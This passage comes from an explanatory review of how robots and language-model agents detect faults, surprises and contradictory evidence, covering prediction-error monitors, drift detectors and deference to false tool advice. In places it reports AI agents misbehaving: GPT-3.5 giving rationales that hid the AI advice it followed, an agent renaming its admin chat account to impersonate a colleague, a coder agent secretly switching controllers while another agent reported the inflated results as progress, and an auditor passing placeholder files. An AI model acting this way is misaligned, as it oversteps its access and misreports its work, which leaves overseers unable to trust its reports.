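These are examples from individual runs, so they don't establish how often such a monitor would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In the arm's run, the overall error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 after the change to the elbow, but it had already reached about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any fixed limit low enough to detect the fault would have interrupted the normal work too. Domberg and Schildbach report that some other changes did not show up in the overall error, though they often affected individual readings. They suggest monitoring the individual readings separately.

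A monitor can also use surprise to decide which sensors to believe. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h))

where h is the agent's memory of what has happened so far, x is the new sensor data and z is the world model's internal description of the present. The divergence is large if the new data change that description a lot. When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a subset of its sensors that makes it low and ignores the rest. In training, it practises with random sensors missing, so that a missing sensor is not itself a surprise.

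In the experiments, random noise, glare, delays and objects blocking the view corrupted the sensors of simulated cars and robots. In the driving simulator, up to five sensors could fail, but at least one always remained unaffected. Agents that selected sensors in this way generally kept up their performance there better than the alternatives.

Agents with only one sensor need a different method. If the world model's error in reconstructing an image is five standard deviations above normal, the agent first tries to clean up the image. If the result is still too unusual, the agent ignores it and continues from its own prediction of what should be there. When the images become acceptable again, the agent returns to the sensor and resets its memory to match. On a task with four lanes of traffic, this method scored best under every kind of noise shown. However, Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge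 that the agent's predictions can drift from the true situation, so a car that ignores its camera can gradually lose track of the road.

In these tests the surprising data came from corrupted sensors, so rejecting that data was right. But if a child ran into the road, a camera that showed the child might also produce more surprise than one that didn't. An agent that always preferred its least surprising sensors could discard the information it most needed.

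### Slow drift and periodic drift

All these changes were abrupt, but many real sensors get worse gradually. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether monitors detect gradual changes, using four simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. Each had a trained controller and a separate world model that predicted its next observation. The monitors tracked the squared prediction error.

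Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and gave the monitor a baseline. Hong then added an offset to the velocity readings. In the steady version, the offset after t steps was ε × t. In the periodic version, it was ε × sin(2π × 0.01t), which swings between +ε and −ε every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

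The detectors belonged to three families:

- The "Doubt Index" smooths the error and raises an alarm if it stays several standard deviations above its baseline for a set number of steps.
- The variance detector raises an alarm if the error fluctuates much more than before, measured over 50 steps.
- The percentile detector checks for errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline, using a window of five steps and no smoothing.

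All three detectors had a sharp threshold for steady drift. They almost never detected the drift below a certain ε and almost always did slightly above it. The threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings, and for the Doubt Index on HalfCheetah it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004. Larger world models predicted more accurately but did not lower the threshold, because the detectors compare errors to a baseline that also shrinks when predictions improve. Greater accuracy did not reliably mean a lower threshold across robots either, since Hopper had the most accurate world model and the highest threshold.

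Hong describes the threshold as a rate of drift, but the experiment cannot separate the rate of drift from its total size. A steady drift of 0.0003 per step produces an offset of 0.21 after 700 steps. If the runs had continued for another 700 steps, a drift half as fast would have produced the same offset, and a detector with a fixed baseline might well have noticed it. The threshold may therefore depend partly on when the runs ended.

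The detectors always missed the periodic drift, even at the highest ε. Hong argues that the positive and negative offsets cancel, so the prediction error contains no trace of the drift. Cancellation cannot explain the result, because the error is squared, which makes it positive in both halves of the cycle, and the percentile detector does not average over anything close to a full cycle.

A simpler explanation is that the periodic drift was much smaller. The steady offset grows to 700 times ε by the end of a full run, whereas the periodic offset never exceeds ε. Hong compares the two on HalfCheetah at an ε of 0.01, so the steady offset reached 7 while the periodic one was never more than 0.01. The steady drift made the signal in the errors about 200 times as strong as normal, and the periodic drift had no visible effect.

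Size may not explain everything, as the thresholds for steady drift show:

| Robot | Threshold ε, Doubt Index | Offset after 700 steps at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

The largest periodic offset was 0.5, far below the figures for Hopper but above the lowest ones for the other three, so we might expect the most sensitive detectors to have picked up some of the drift. The Walker2d results are also puzzling. The detectors there raised false alarms in 12–44% of runs with almost no drift, yet Hong reports detection rates close to zero under periodic drift. Perhaps those rates exclude false alarms. Settling the question would require repeating the experiment with periodic and steady offsets that reach the same size.

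Hopper had a different problem, which Hong calls "collapse before awareness". With a steady drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Slower drift sometimes left Hopper standing long enough for an alarm, and much faster drift was obvious within a few steps, so the dangerous rates were in between. Hopper was already fragile and fell in about half the runs with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall much sooner. A more sensitive detector might have reacted in time, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Hong recommends external monitoring for such robots.

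Hong also tried a CUSUM. It raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without drift, and Hong concluded that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to world models. That conclusion is too strong, because engineers could choose h differently. The usual tables for choosing h assume independent errors with a constant average, but a running robot's errors are likely to rise and fall with its stride. Engineers could instead choose h from recordings of normal runs, much as Hong set the other detectors from a baseline.

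### A robot that cannot represent what a person wants

A robot may also have a wrong model of the person it works with. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations or from pushes that correct its movements. In the main example, the arm moves cups from a shelf to a table. It can represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Its model of the person, θ, is the weight the person gives to each concern.

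If the person actually wants the cup kept away from their body, no θ is right. An ordinary Bayesian learner would still treat each demonstration as evidence about the three weights and could become confident in the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues' robot therefore also estimates how well it understands the person. It assumes that the probability of a movement x is

P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β C_θ(x))

where C_θ(x) is the cost of the movement under the weights θ, so that movements the person would dislike have a high cost. The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour fits the robot's account of their aims. At a high β, the robot expects the person to choose almost the best movement available. At β = 0, it treats all movements as equally likely.

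Suppose a person can choose among three movements, which have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some θ. If they choose the one with cost 0, a high β explains the choice best. If they choose the one with cost 2, the best explanation is β = 0, which gives that movement a probability of one third; any higher β makes it less likely. If the choice looks poor under every θ the robot can represent, β will be low for all of them. At β = 0, every θ gives the choice the same probability, so the robot's beliefs about the weights don't change.

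That is roughly what happened in the examples. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot put most of its probability on the correct weights and the highest β. After a real person's less precise demonstration, it favored the same weights but a somewhat lower β. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

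Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to a low β. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask what they mean, and one carrying out its own task could ignore the correction and continue. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but if the person was pushing the arm away from their body, the robot will still come too close.

The estimate can also fail to reveal that a person wants something the robot can't represent. The more objectives a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to explain any single correction fairly well. The robot may then attribute the remaining mismatch to the person's clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues think only more, and more varied, input can solve this, since a wrong objective that fits one correction is unlikely to fit them all. Even a very low β doesn't show whether the person wants something the robot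 can't represent or is pushing at random. Jiménez and colleagues found a similar confusion in neural networks, where a systematic mistake raised the estimate of random noise.

### What a surprise leaves open

A large prediction error shows that something the model considered unlikely has happened, but the cause may be the sensor, the world or the model. In Domberg and Schildbach's experiments, the broomstick was an unexpected event in the world. The same quadcopter also climbed more slowly than its world model predicted throughout the flight, which was a fault in the model. While preparing the real flights, Domberg and Schildbach also used prediction errors to find flipped coordinates and delayed sensor readings.

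The right response to a prediction error depends on its cause. The system should ignore a sensor that has failed, but if the world has changed, it should believe the sensor and react, and if its model was wrong all along, it should learn from the error. Zollicoffer and colleagues' agents were built for sensor failure, and their policy of trusting predictions over observations would be dangerous in the other two cases.

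The size of a prediction error often can't show what caused it. Suppose sensor failures are ten times as common as changes in the surroundings, and each is equally likely to produce the observed error. The error makes both far more probable than before, but a failed sensor is still ten times as likely as a change in the surroundings. Only evidence that is more likely under one cause than the other can change those odds.

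The pattern of errors sometimes indicates their cause. Domberg and Schildbach found that a fault in one joint mostly affected readings from that joint and whatever it touched, while a change in gravity caused small errors in many readings. A brief error suggests a passing event, while a persistent one suggests a lasting change or a faulty model. But Hajiyev and Caliskan, in *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence*, note that the error statistics of an aircraft's Kalman filter change whether the fault is in a sensor or in an actuator, the part that moves a control surface. They had to develop a separate method to tell the two apart.

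A second sensor can help if it doesn't share the suspected fault, as when American officers checked their displays against sensors that showed no missiles. Some AI systems for scientific research now sort anomalies by likely source before they revise a hypothesis. A system that can act can also test the source of an error. For example, a robot that detects a dark patch in its camera image can turn the camera. A patch that stays in the same part of the image is probably dirt on the lens, while one that moves with the scene is probably an object in front of the robot.

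## Experiments that give language models evidence against their conclusions

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put people and language models in a position much like Petrov's. Each participant judged five imagined nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea from 25 early-warning indicators. Some also saw a risk estimate that they believed came from a military AI system, but Tao had chosen its contents. People had 1 minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

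The experiment included 113 people. Among those whose AI system had been right in all four earlier crises, 31.4% (11 of 35) launched a strike, compared with 8.8% (3 of 34) of those who had no AI system. In a third group, which had seen the system badly overestimate the risk in one earlier crisis, 9.1% (4 of 44) launched a strike.

The AI system's estimate drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so at best it offered a better reading of them. Its record of four correct crises in a row was also weak evidence of accuracy, since a system that is wrong half the time would match it about once in 16 attempts. One visible failure removed the effect. That may not have made people better judges, because the fifth crisis, like the alarms in the missile-warning stories, was always a false alarm, so participants could do well just by ignoring the system.

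Tao gave the same survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs per condition. Without the AI system, neither ever launched in the fifth crisis. With a system that had been reliable, GPT-4 launched in four runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence that the system made a difference. If it made none, four launches among 20 runs would all fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. Both language models are several generations old, so we can't infer much about current ones from these rates.

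In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave an explanation that did not mention the AI system. The explanation was instead that the early-warning data looked dangerous, though the model had never launched on those data alone. Anyone reading it would think that the data and the AI system had independently pointed to an attack.

### Claims that language models check and claims they accept

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Research on people separates errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, when someone misses a problem that the machine did not flag. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman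 and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed this over-reliance to how people divide their attention. That explanation does not easily apply to a language model that can read 25 indicators at once.

Tao did not include a group that received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may have been deference to any adviser. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran a more controlled experiment that compared true and false advice about the same thing, using language models that look for security flaws in computer code. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known flaw and the other with the flaw repaired, usually by adding a missing safety check. The language model saw the code with notes from an automatic code-analysis program. Some of the notes were false. A false assurance stated that the flawed function contained the missing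 check, and a false alarm stated that the repaired function lacked it. The model could test either claim by reading the code.

Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with eleven language-model setups from four companies. False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the language models disputed them far more often than the false assurances. An alarm about a missing check prompts the model to search for it, and in the repaired function the model finds it, whereas an assurance gives the model no reason to look.

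This seems to conflict with Tao's result, in which language models often accepted a false alarm. The results may differ because a search can find a line of code that refutes the claim that a safety check is missing, but no single calm indicator refutes a 67% chance of attack. If the pattern that Liu and Gao found holds elsewhere, an AI agent monitoring a warning system might examine alarms fairly well but still accept a false report that everything is normal.

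The language models could often have caught the false assurances. In an early test, Liu and Gao noticed that deepseek-chat was almost always right about what individual pieces of code did, yet sometimes followed a note instead of its own correct judgement. They then had it check each note against the code in a separate step and showed it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second language model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant. Adding instructions to be sceptical to the original prompt did not help reliably, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao retested it on new data.

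Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured more directly how often language models use answers that they reject when checking them. In over ten million trials, twelve language models either judged whether a proposed answer was correct or solved the same problem after a tool, a user or another source had proposed that answer. On logic puzzles, the models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when judging. In the most extreme case, one model rejected every rule-breaking solution when judging but used all of those solutions when solving.

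Because the judging and the solving took place in separate trials, a language model may not have run the check while solving. But Kawada and Kellis also examined the internal activity of some language models as they worked. In Llama, they could tell from this activity whether the proposed answer was valid, but artificially changing that signal had almost no effect on the final answer. The same intervention did change Gemma's answer. So Llama had the relevant information during the task, but its answer barely depended on it.

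They describe the effect of a proposed answer with a formula that resembles Bayes' rule:

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^w × t(y)

Here q(y) is the probability the language model gave answer y before the proposal e arrived. The factor t(y) is the boost to the proposed answer and equals 1 for all other answers. A Bayesian reasoner would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured values of w were between 0.20 and 0.65.

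Suppose a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. A language model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 127 over 137, and the calculator's report multiplies the odds for 137 by 20 (both figures are invented). With w = 1, the model still favours 127 by about 5 to 1. With w = 0.4, its original odds count as only about 6 to 1, so it favours 137 by about 3 to 1.

The exponent works like the one in a tempered posterior, except that it weakens the reasoner's earlier view instead of the new data. This could be sensible if the earlier view was overconfident, much as temperature scaling corrects an overconfident classifier, but it is harmful if the earlier view was sound. Kawada and Kellis found that the same advice could help a weak language model and harm a strong one. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when the language model was already likely to make the same mistake,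 so a tool that tends to make the same mistakes as its user is especially dangerous.

### Faults that nobody announces

In all these experiments, someone showed the language model a doubtful claim. An agent at work more often has to notice on its own that something has gone wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with 270 simulated tools, such as weather services and flight-booking systems. They built 400 tasks and ran each one normally and with four kinds of fault. An announced fault returned an error message. A silent fault returned a response in the right format but with wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either could be permanent or temporary, and if it was temporary, calling the tool again would work.

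The table shows how often, to the nearest percent, three of the nine language models completed the tasks when the fault was temporary. In the "warned" columns, the instructions mentioned that tools might fail and explained how to recover.

| Language model | No fault | Announced | Silent | Announced, warned | Silent, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 6% | 76% | 28% |
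| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 7% | 65% | 43% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% | 8% | 66% | 15% |

The benchmark scores recovery and does not record whether an agent noticed the fault. An agent can fix a temporary fault by calling the tool again, whether or not there is an error message. On average, agents that had the warning recovered from about 81% of temporary faults that came with an error message but only about 28% of silent ones. They evidently knew how to respond, so most of that difference probably comes from failing to notice the fault. Some of it may be unavoidable, because a corrupted value can look ordinary. Even so, a general warning raised Gemini's success from 7% to 43%, which means many of the faults were detectable by an agent looking for them.

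Among the six open-weight language models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of about 18 percentage points in normal task completion, but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. Six models from different developers are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

In the change-detection tasks of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could detect a rule change that they had been told to expect. The agents first explored small grid worlds in which coloured objects moved according to hidden rules. They could press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. They then entered a version of the same world in which one rule would change at some point, and had to identify the first step at which the change was visible. An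 exact answer earned full credit, a late one earned partial credit, and a premature one earned nothing.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 19.8% on these tasks. It did better at filling in a hidden part of a scene (44.2%) and at planning how to reach a goal (55.8%). Its overall score was 39.9%, against 90.2% for people. The human figure, drawn from 517 participants, is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents people who were doing well. People also watched a moving picture, whereas the language models read each grid as lists of colour names. That could explain part of the gap, especially in a task that depends on seeing when a movement looks wrong.

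Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, took random actions, and compared the results with what should have happened. It too did worse than people on change detection. A changed rule about clicking on a red square, for example, has no visible effect until someone clicks on one, so finding the change depends on trying the right actions.

People seemed to explore in ways that made such changes easier to find. They reset the world at least once in every environment and often repeated nearly the same actions afterwards, as an experimenter would to test one thing at a time. The five language models in the main study spent less than 7% of their actions on resets and waiting combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that resetting caused the better scores.

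In some runs of the hidden-scene tasks, language models recognized that what they were seeing contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still used those rules to choose an answer.

### Evidence that agents gather themselves

A scientific investigation requires repeatedly noticing contradictory results and acting on them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required following a known procedure, while others required finding something hidden. In one of the latter, the agent had a limited amount of a solution and had to identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents, heating the sample or watching for a change of colour.

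To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of trajectories. It marked where an agent stated a hypothesis, tested it, received evidence, drew a conclusion, changed its view or committed to an answer, and then marked how these steps were connected. The results for the whole sample were:

| Pattern in the reasoning | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
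| Obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

A language model labelled the trajectories, which is a possible weakness, particularly since it was also one of the three models under study. But on 25 trajectories that human experts also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

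A bigger problem is how to interpret the percentages. They count trajectories in which a pattern occurs at all, so the 68% that ignored evidence would include an agent that used nineteen results and ignored the twentieth. Ignoring evidence was most common, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, but the best agents had nearly perfect scores there, so many of the ignored results may not have mattered. The 60% rate in tasks that required testing hypotheses is more worrying because agents were much less successful at them. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis was right had no reason to revise it, so a low rate of revision after refutation is a fault only if the evidence did refute something.

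Ríos-García and colleagues then tried to help the agents by starting them partway through a successful earlier run, including its reasoning and tool results. The agents received either the first one or two steps or nearly the whole run. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning predictor, one or two steps were enough to improve the success rate. In the three hardest areas (identifying molecules from spectra, identifying ions, and planning chemical syntheses), success improved only when the agents received all but the last step or two, which left little of the problem to solve.

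They conclude that better scaffolding, the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory, cannot fix the reasoning, and that developers will have to train models to reason better. In their statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounts for 1.5%. But the analysis compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Neither forced the agent to test its hypothesis or respond to a contradiction, so the result is weak evidence about scaffolds that do.

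*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though two of its authors also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. It cites 2025 experiments by Ding and Li in which language models extended known results step by step but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues think one reason is that scientific papers seldom describe failed attempts, so language models have few examples of how researchers give up an idea.

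### Keeping an answer after its evidence has gone

A trajectory may contain dozens of results, and it is often unclear which of them should have changed the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoided this problem by editing the data so that they knew what a change in the evidence should do. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question they prepared three edited versions of the data files:

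- In the first, they shuffled and renamed items without affecting the answer.
- In the second, they withdrew the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the third, they reversed it, so that the data supported a different option.

One question was which gene marked the endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a study of human hamstring tendons. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and still chose it as "the only option left". When they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, the data supported PAX7 instead. The agent still chose PECAM1 in 11 of the 16 runs on this version and chose PAX7 in the other five.

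The table gives results for five language models on all 18 questions, with three runs of each version. "Grounded" is the share of runs in which the agent answered correctly on the original data, either changed its answer or reported the problem when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

| Language model | Correct | Correct without data | Reported missing evidence | Followed reversal | Grounded |
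|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |

Shuffling and renaming changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the responses to the other edits were not just random variation. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are the newest systems tested in this section's experiments, though companies have since released stronger ones.

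The agents noticed missing evidence more often than the table suggests, because its third column of results counts only explicit statements that the data could not support an answer. Agents also rated how well the data supported their choice, and Claude agents still claimed full support in only 16% of runs once the evidence was missing. Their average stated confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100. The median run took 49 seconds instead of 30, and agents usually spent the extra time confirming that the gene or group of cells was absent. Most of them still gave the original answer, including 84% of those that had explicitly said the data could not settle the question.

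The format of the test explains some of this. An agent that must choose one of four genes and can see that three don't fit is right to pick the fourth. Zhang and Li therefore repeated the experiment with a fifth option, that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never chose it when the data were intact. The share of credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In many of the original runs, then, the agents had noticed the problem but had no way to report it.

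This explanation works less well for reversed evidence, because the data then supported one of the available answers. The Claude agents kept the original answer in 30% of these runs. When they kept it, they claimed full support from the data only 13% of the time, so they had usually noticed that something did not fit. Yet in most of these cases they never mentioned a conflict, and a reader would not have learned that the data supported a different answer. Agents chose the extra option in only 6% of the runs, so it made little difference.

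Zhang and Li also found that the benchmark's scoring encourages this behaviour. It compares each answer with the original key, so an agent gets full marks for ignoring the reversed data and no credit for following them. Language models acting as judges had the same fault when they could see the key, even though they could also read the analysis. Their grades improved considerably after Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough.

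### When the theory deserves more trust than the data

Keeping the original answer was sometimes the better choice. One question was about the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the rod cells of the eye. Zhang and Li moved its values from the rods to the cones, the cells used for colour vision. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 found rhodopsin highest in cones, wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from general knowledge of biology. Zhang and Li count this as a failure to follow the evidence, although the agent was correct that the column was wrong.

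Suppose one data file in 1,000 has a fault that would produce this result, and the chance that biologists are wrong about rhodopsin is one in a million. The file is then about 1,000 times as likely to be faulty as to contain a discovery. The same calculation supports an officer's doubts about a missile alarm. An agent that always followed the data would score perfectly on tests with reversed evidence, but it would also believe every false alarm.

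Correct data sometimes contradict an accepted theory. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers believed to be impossible. Many of them rejected the result for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues, who cite this case, suspect that a system trained on the published literature would also have dismissed the observation.

Zhang and Li found little sign that agents considered how plausible a reversal was. If the agents had done so, they should have followed biologically unremarkable reversals, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, much more often than strange ones. They followed 67% of the unremarkable reversals, compared with 61% of all reversals.

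The agents' prior knowledge clearly had a large influence. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which left the evidence intact but made the answer much harder to recall. Without any data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. With the data, their accuracy hardly changed. They also followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names, and Opus 5.5 followed it every time. The agents could therefore analyse the altered data, but when they saw the real names they had often set the results aside in favour of what they remembered. This may become more common as language models learn more. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly on the original data but had the two lowest grounded scores.

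A similar test uses altered laws of physics, so that the familiar answer is wrong. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) simulated worlds whose laws differ slightly from the real ones and gave an agent running on Claude Code a table of observations from each. The instructions used neutral names, so they didn't reveal that a problem was about gravity or springs, for example. In one set of worlds, gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^2.3 instead of Newton's 1/r². In another, the drag on a moving object grew as the 1.6th power of its speed, instead of in proportion to speed as in the familiar simple law.

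The agent recovered the altered law of gravity in four of five worlds. Under Newton's law, a single planet's closest point to its star stays in the same direction on every orbit. Under the altered law, that point moves around the star, by about 70 degrees per orbit if the orbit is nearly circular. In one run that Chauhan examined closely, the agent cited this movement as its reason for rejecting Newton's exponent of 2, and it arrived at a value of about 2.30. It could not have explained the movement by keeping Newton's law and changing only the strength of gravity.

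The agent recovered the altered drag law in only one of five worlds. In one of the failures, its own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent still reported the familiar linear law on the grounds that it was simpler.

The choice was understandable, because the linear law also passed both of Chauhan's tests on new data, with typical errors of about 2% and 8%, under the 10% limit. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two laws that fit about equally well. But these two laws agree only over the speeds that the tests covered. If they give the same drag at one speed, then at ten times that speed the true drag is about four times what the linear law predicts.

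Chauhan's study is unfinished. The paper covers 23 of the 60 planned combinations of world and law, and only two of the completed runs used the familiar laws. That is too few for a comparison, so the results cannot show that prior knowledge caused the failures. The agent missed the altered spring law in all five attempts, but that problem may just have been harder.

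## Records of language-model agents at work

Chauhan knew which law had been altered in each simulated world, so it was clear what the agent should have noticed. Records of ordinary work can show whether agents notice errors that nobody planted, but someone has to work out afterwards what the errors were. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 95 failed runs from two public collections. In most of the runs, a team of agents tried to answer a research question, with one directing others that had roles such as searching the web or writing code.

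### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues had Claude read each trajectory and record the earliest error that led to the failure. This error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. The most common kinds were bad decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. The agent never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 it acknowledged the evidence but carried on, together 88% of the 68. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, which also failed.

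An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in a different form. Wang and colleagues estimate that going back to a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it.

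The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence. An agent that noticed a contradiction and corrected its error would usually have succeeded, and its run would not be in the collections. If agents had made 1,000 errors that something in the trajectory contradicted, and corrected 932 of them in time, the remaining 68 could look exactly like the 68 in the study. By contrast, Ríos-García and colleagues included successful runs in their sample, and found unused evidence in 68% of trajectories.

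There are other reasons for caution. Claude read each run to the end before looking for contradictory evidence, and a clue is easier to spot when you know something went wrong. Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check Claude's labels. They could compare only the position of the error with earlier human labels, and Claude placed it within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. The collections date from 2025, so the agents in them are well behind current ones.

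In 55% of the runs from Magentic-One, one of the two main systems, a content filter stopped the directing agent before it finished, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. We can't tell whether the agents in those runs would have used the evidence later.

### Eighty-one turns without a reply

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a different collection, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex, and waited.

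For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The trajectory twice displayed information that contradicted the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, but the agent never reacted.

The lack of a reply was also evidence that Alex did not have the message, and this evidence grew stronger with every turn. If a colleague who had received the message had a 5% chance of replying on any given turn, the chance of 81 turns without a reply would be about 1.6%. The silence alone should then have cut the odds that Alex had the message by a factor of more than 60. The agent could have inferred this without knowing what had gone wrong. NORAD's staff made a similar inference in 1960, when the alarm came with no predictions of where missiles would land.

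### Robots that never touched their targets

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe failures in a system they built to carry out research using teams of agents, with separate agents acting as scientist, coder and auditor. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, yet every episode was recorded as completing normally, and the agents did not notice anything wrong.

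Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any internal model of what results to expect. A very crude expectation would have been enough to reveal the problem. Even a robot that touched its target in only 1% of episodes would have about a three-in-a-million chance of going 1,280 episodes without a touch. But someone had to think of counting touches, and the agents instead relied on a completion message that was the same whether or not the robot worked.

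Even when the system noticed bad results, it did not always diagnose them correctly. In another project, a search program's reward was inverted, so the program kept exploring the worst option. When asked about the poor performance, the system attributed it to an ordinary feature of the search method and did not inspect the rewards. In other cases, it accepted a weaker definition of success. One success rate rose from zero to 100% because the criterion had become easier to meet.

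The paper's appendix gives a longer history of one project, which tried to combine several weaker robot controllers to beat the best single one. The coder agent's program secretly switched to the best controller whenever the choice of controller was uncertain. For weeks, the scientist agent reported the resulting success rates as progress. The human researchers found the rates implausibly high, read the code and discovered the switch. About ten rounds of work had to be thrown away.

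In the same project, the auditor agent also approved more than thirty results files that contained only placeholders. It had checked that the folders existed and that the number of files was right, but had not opened them. Other agents then drafted a paper about the results. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same files and the auditor's report to a single language model and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. The model opened the files and found the problem immediately.

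One explanation in the appendix is that each agent assumed another had done the checking. That is plausible, but the researchers built the test around a failure they already knew about, and the appendix describes only one such trial. The auditor's other reports were also of limited use as warnings, because it found problems in all 105 audits and passed the empty files with its mildest verdict.

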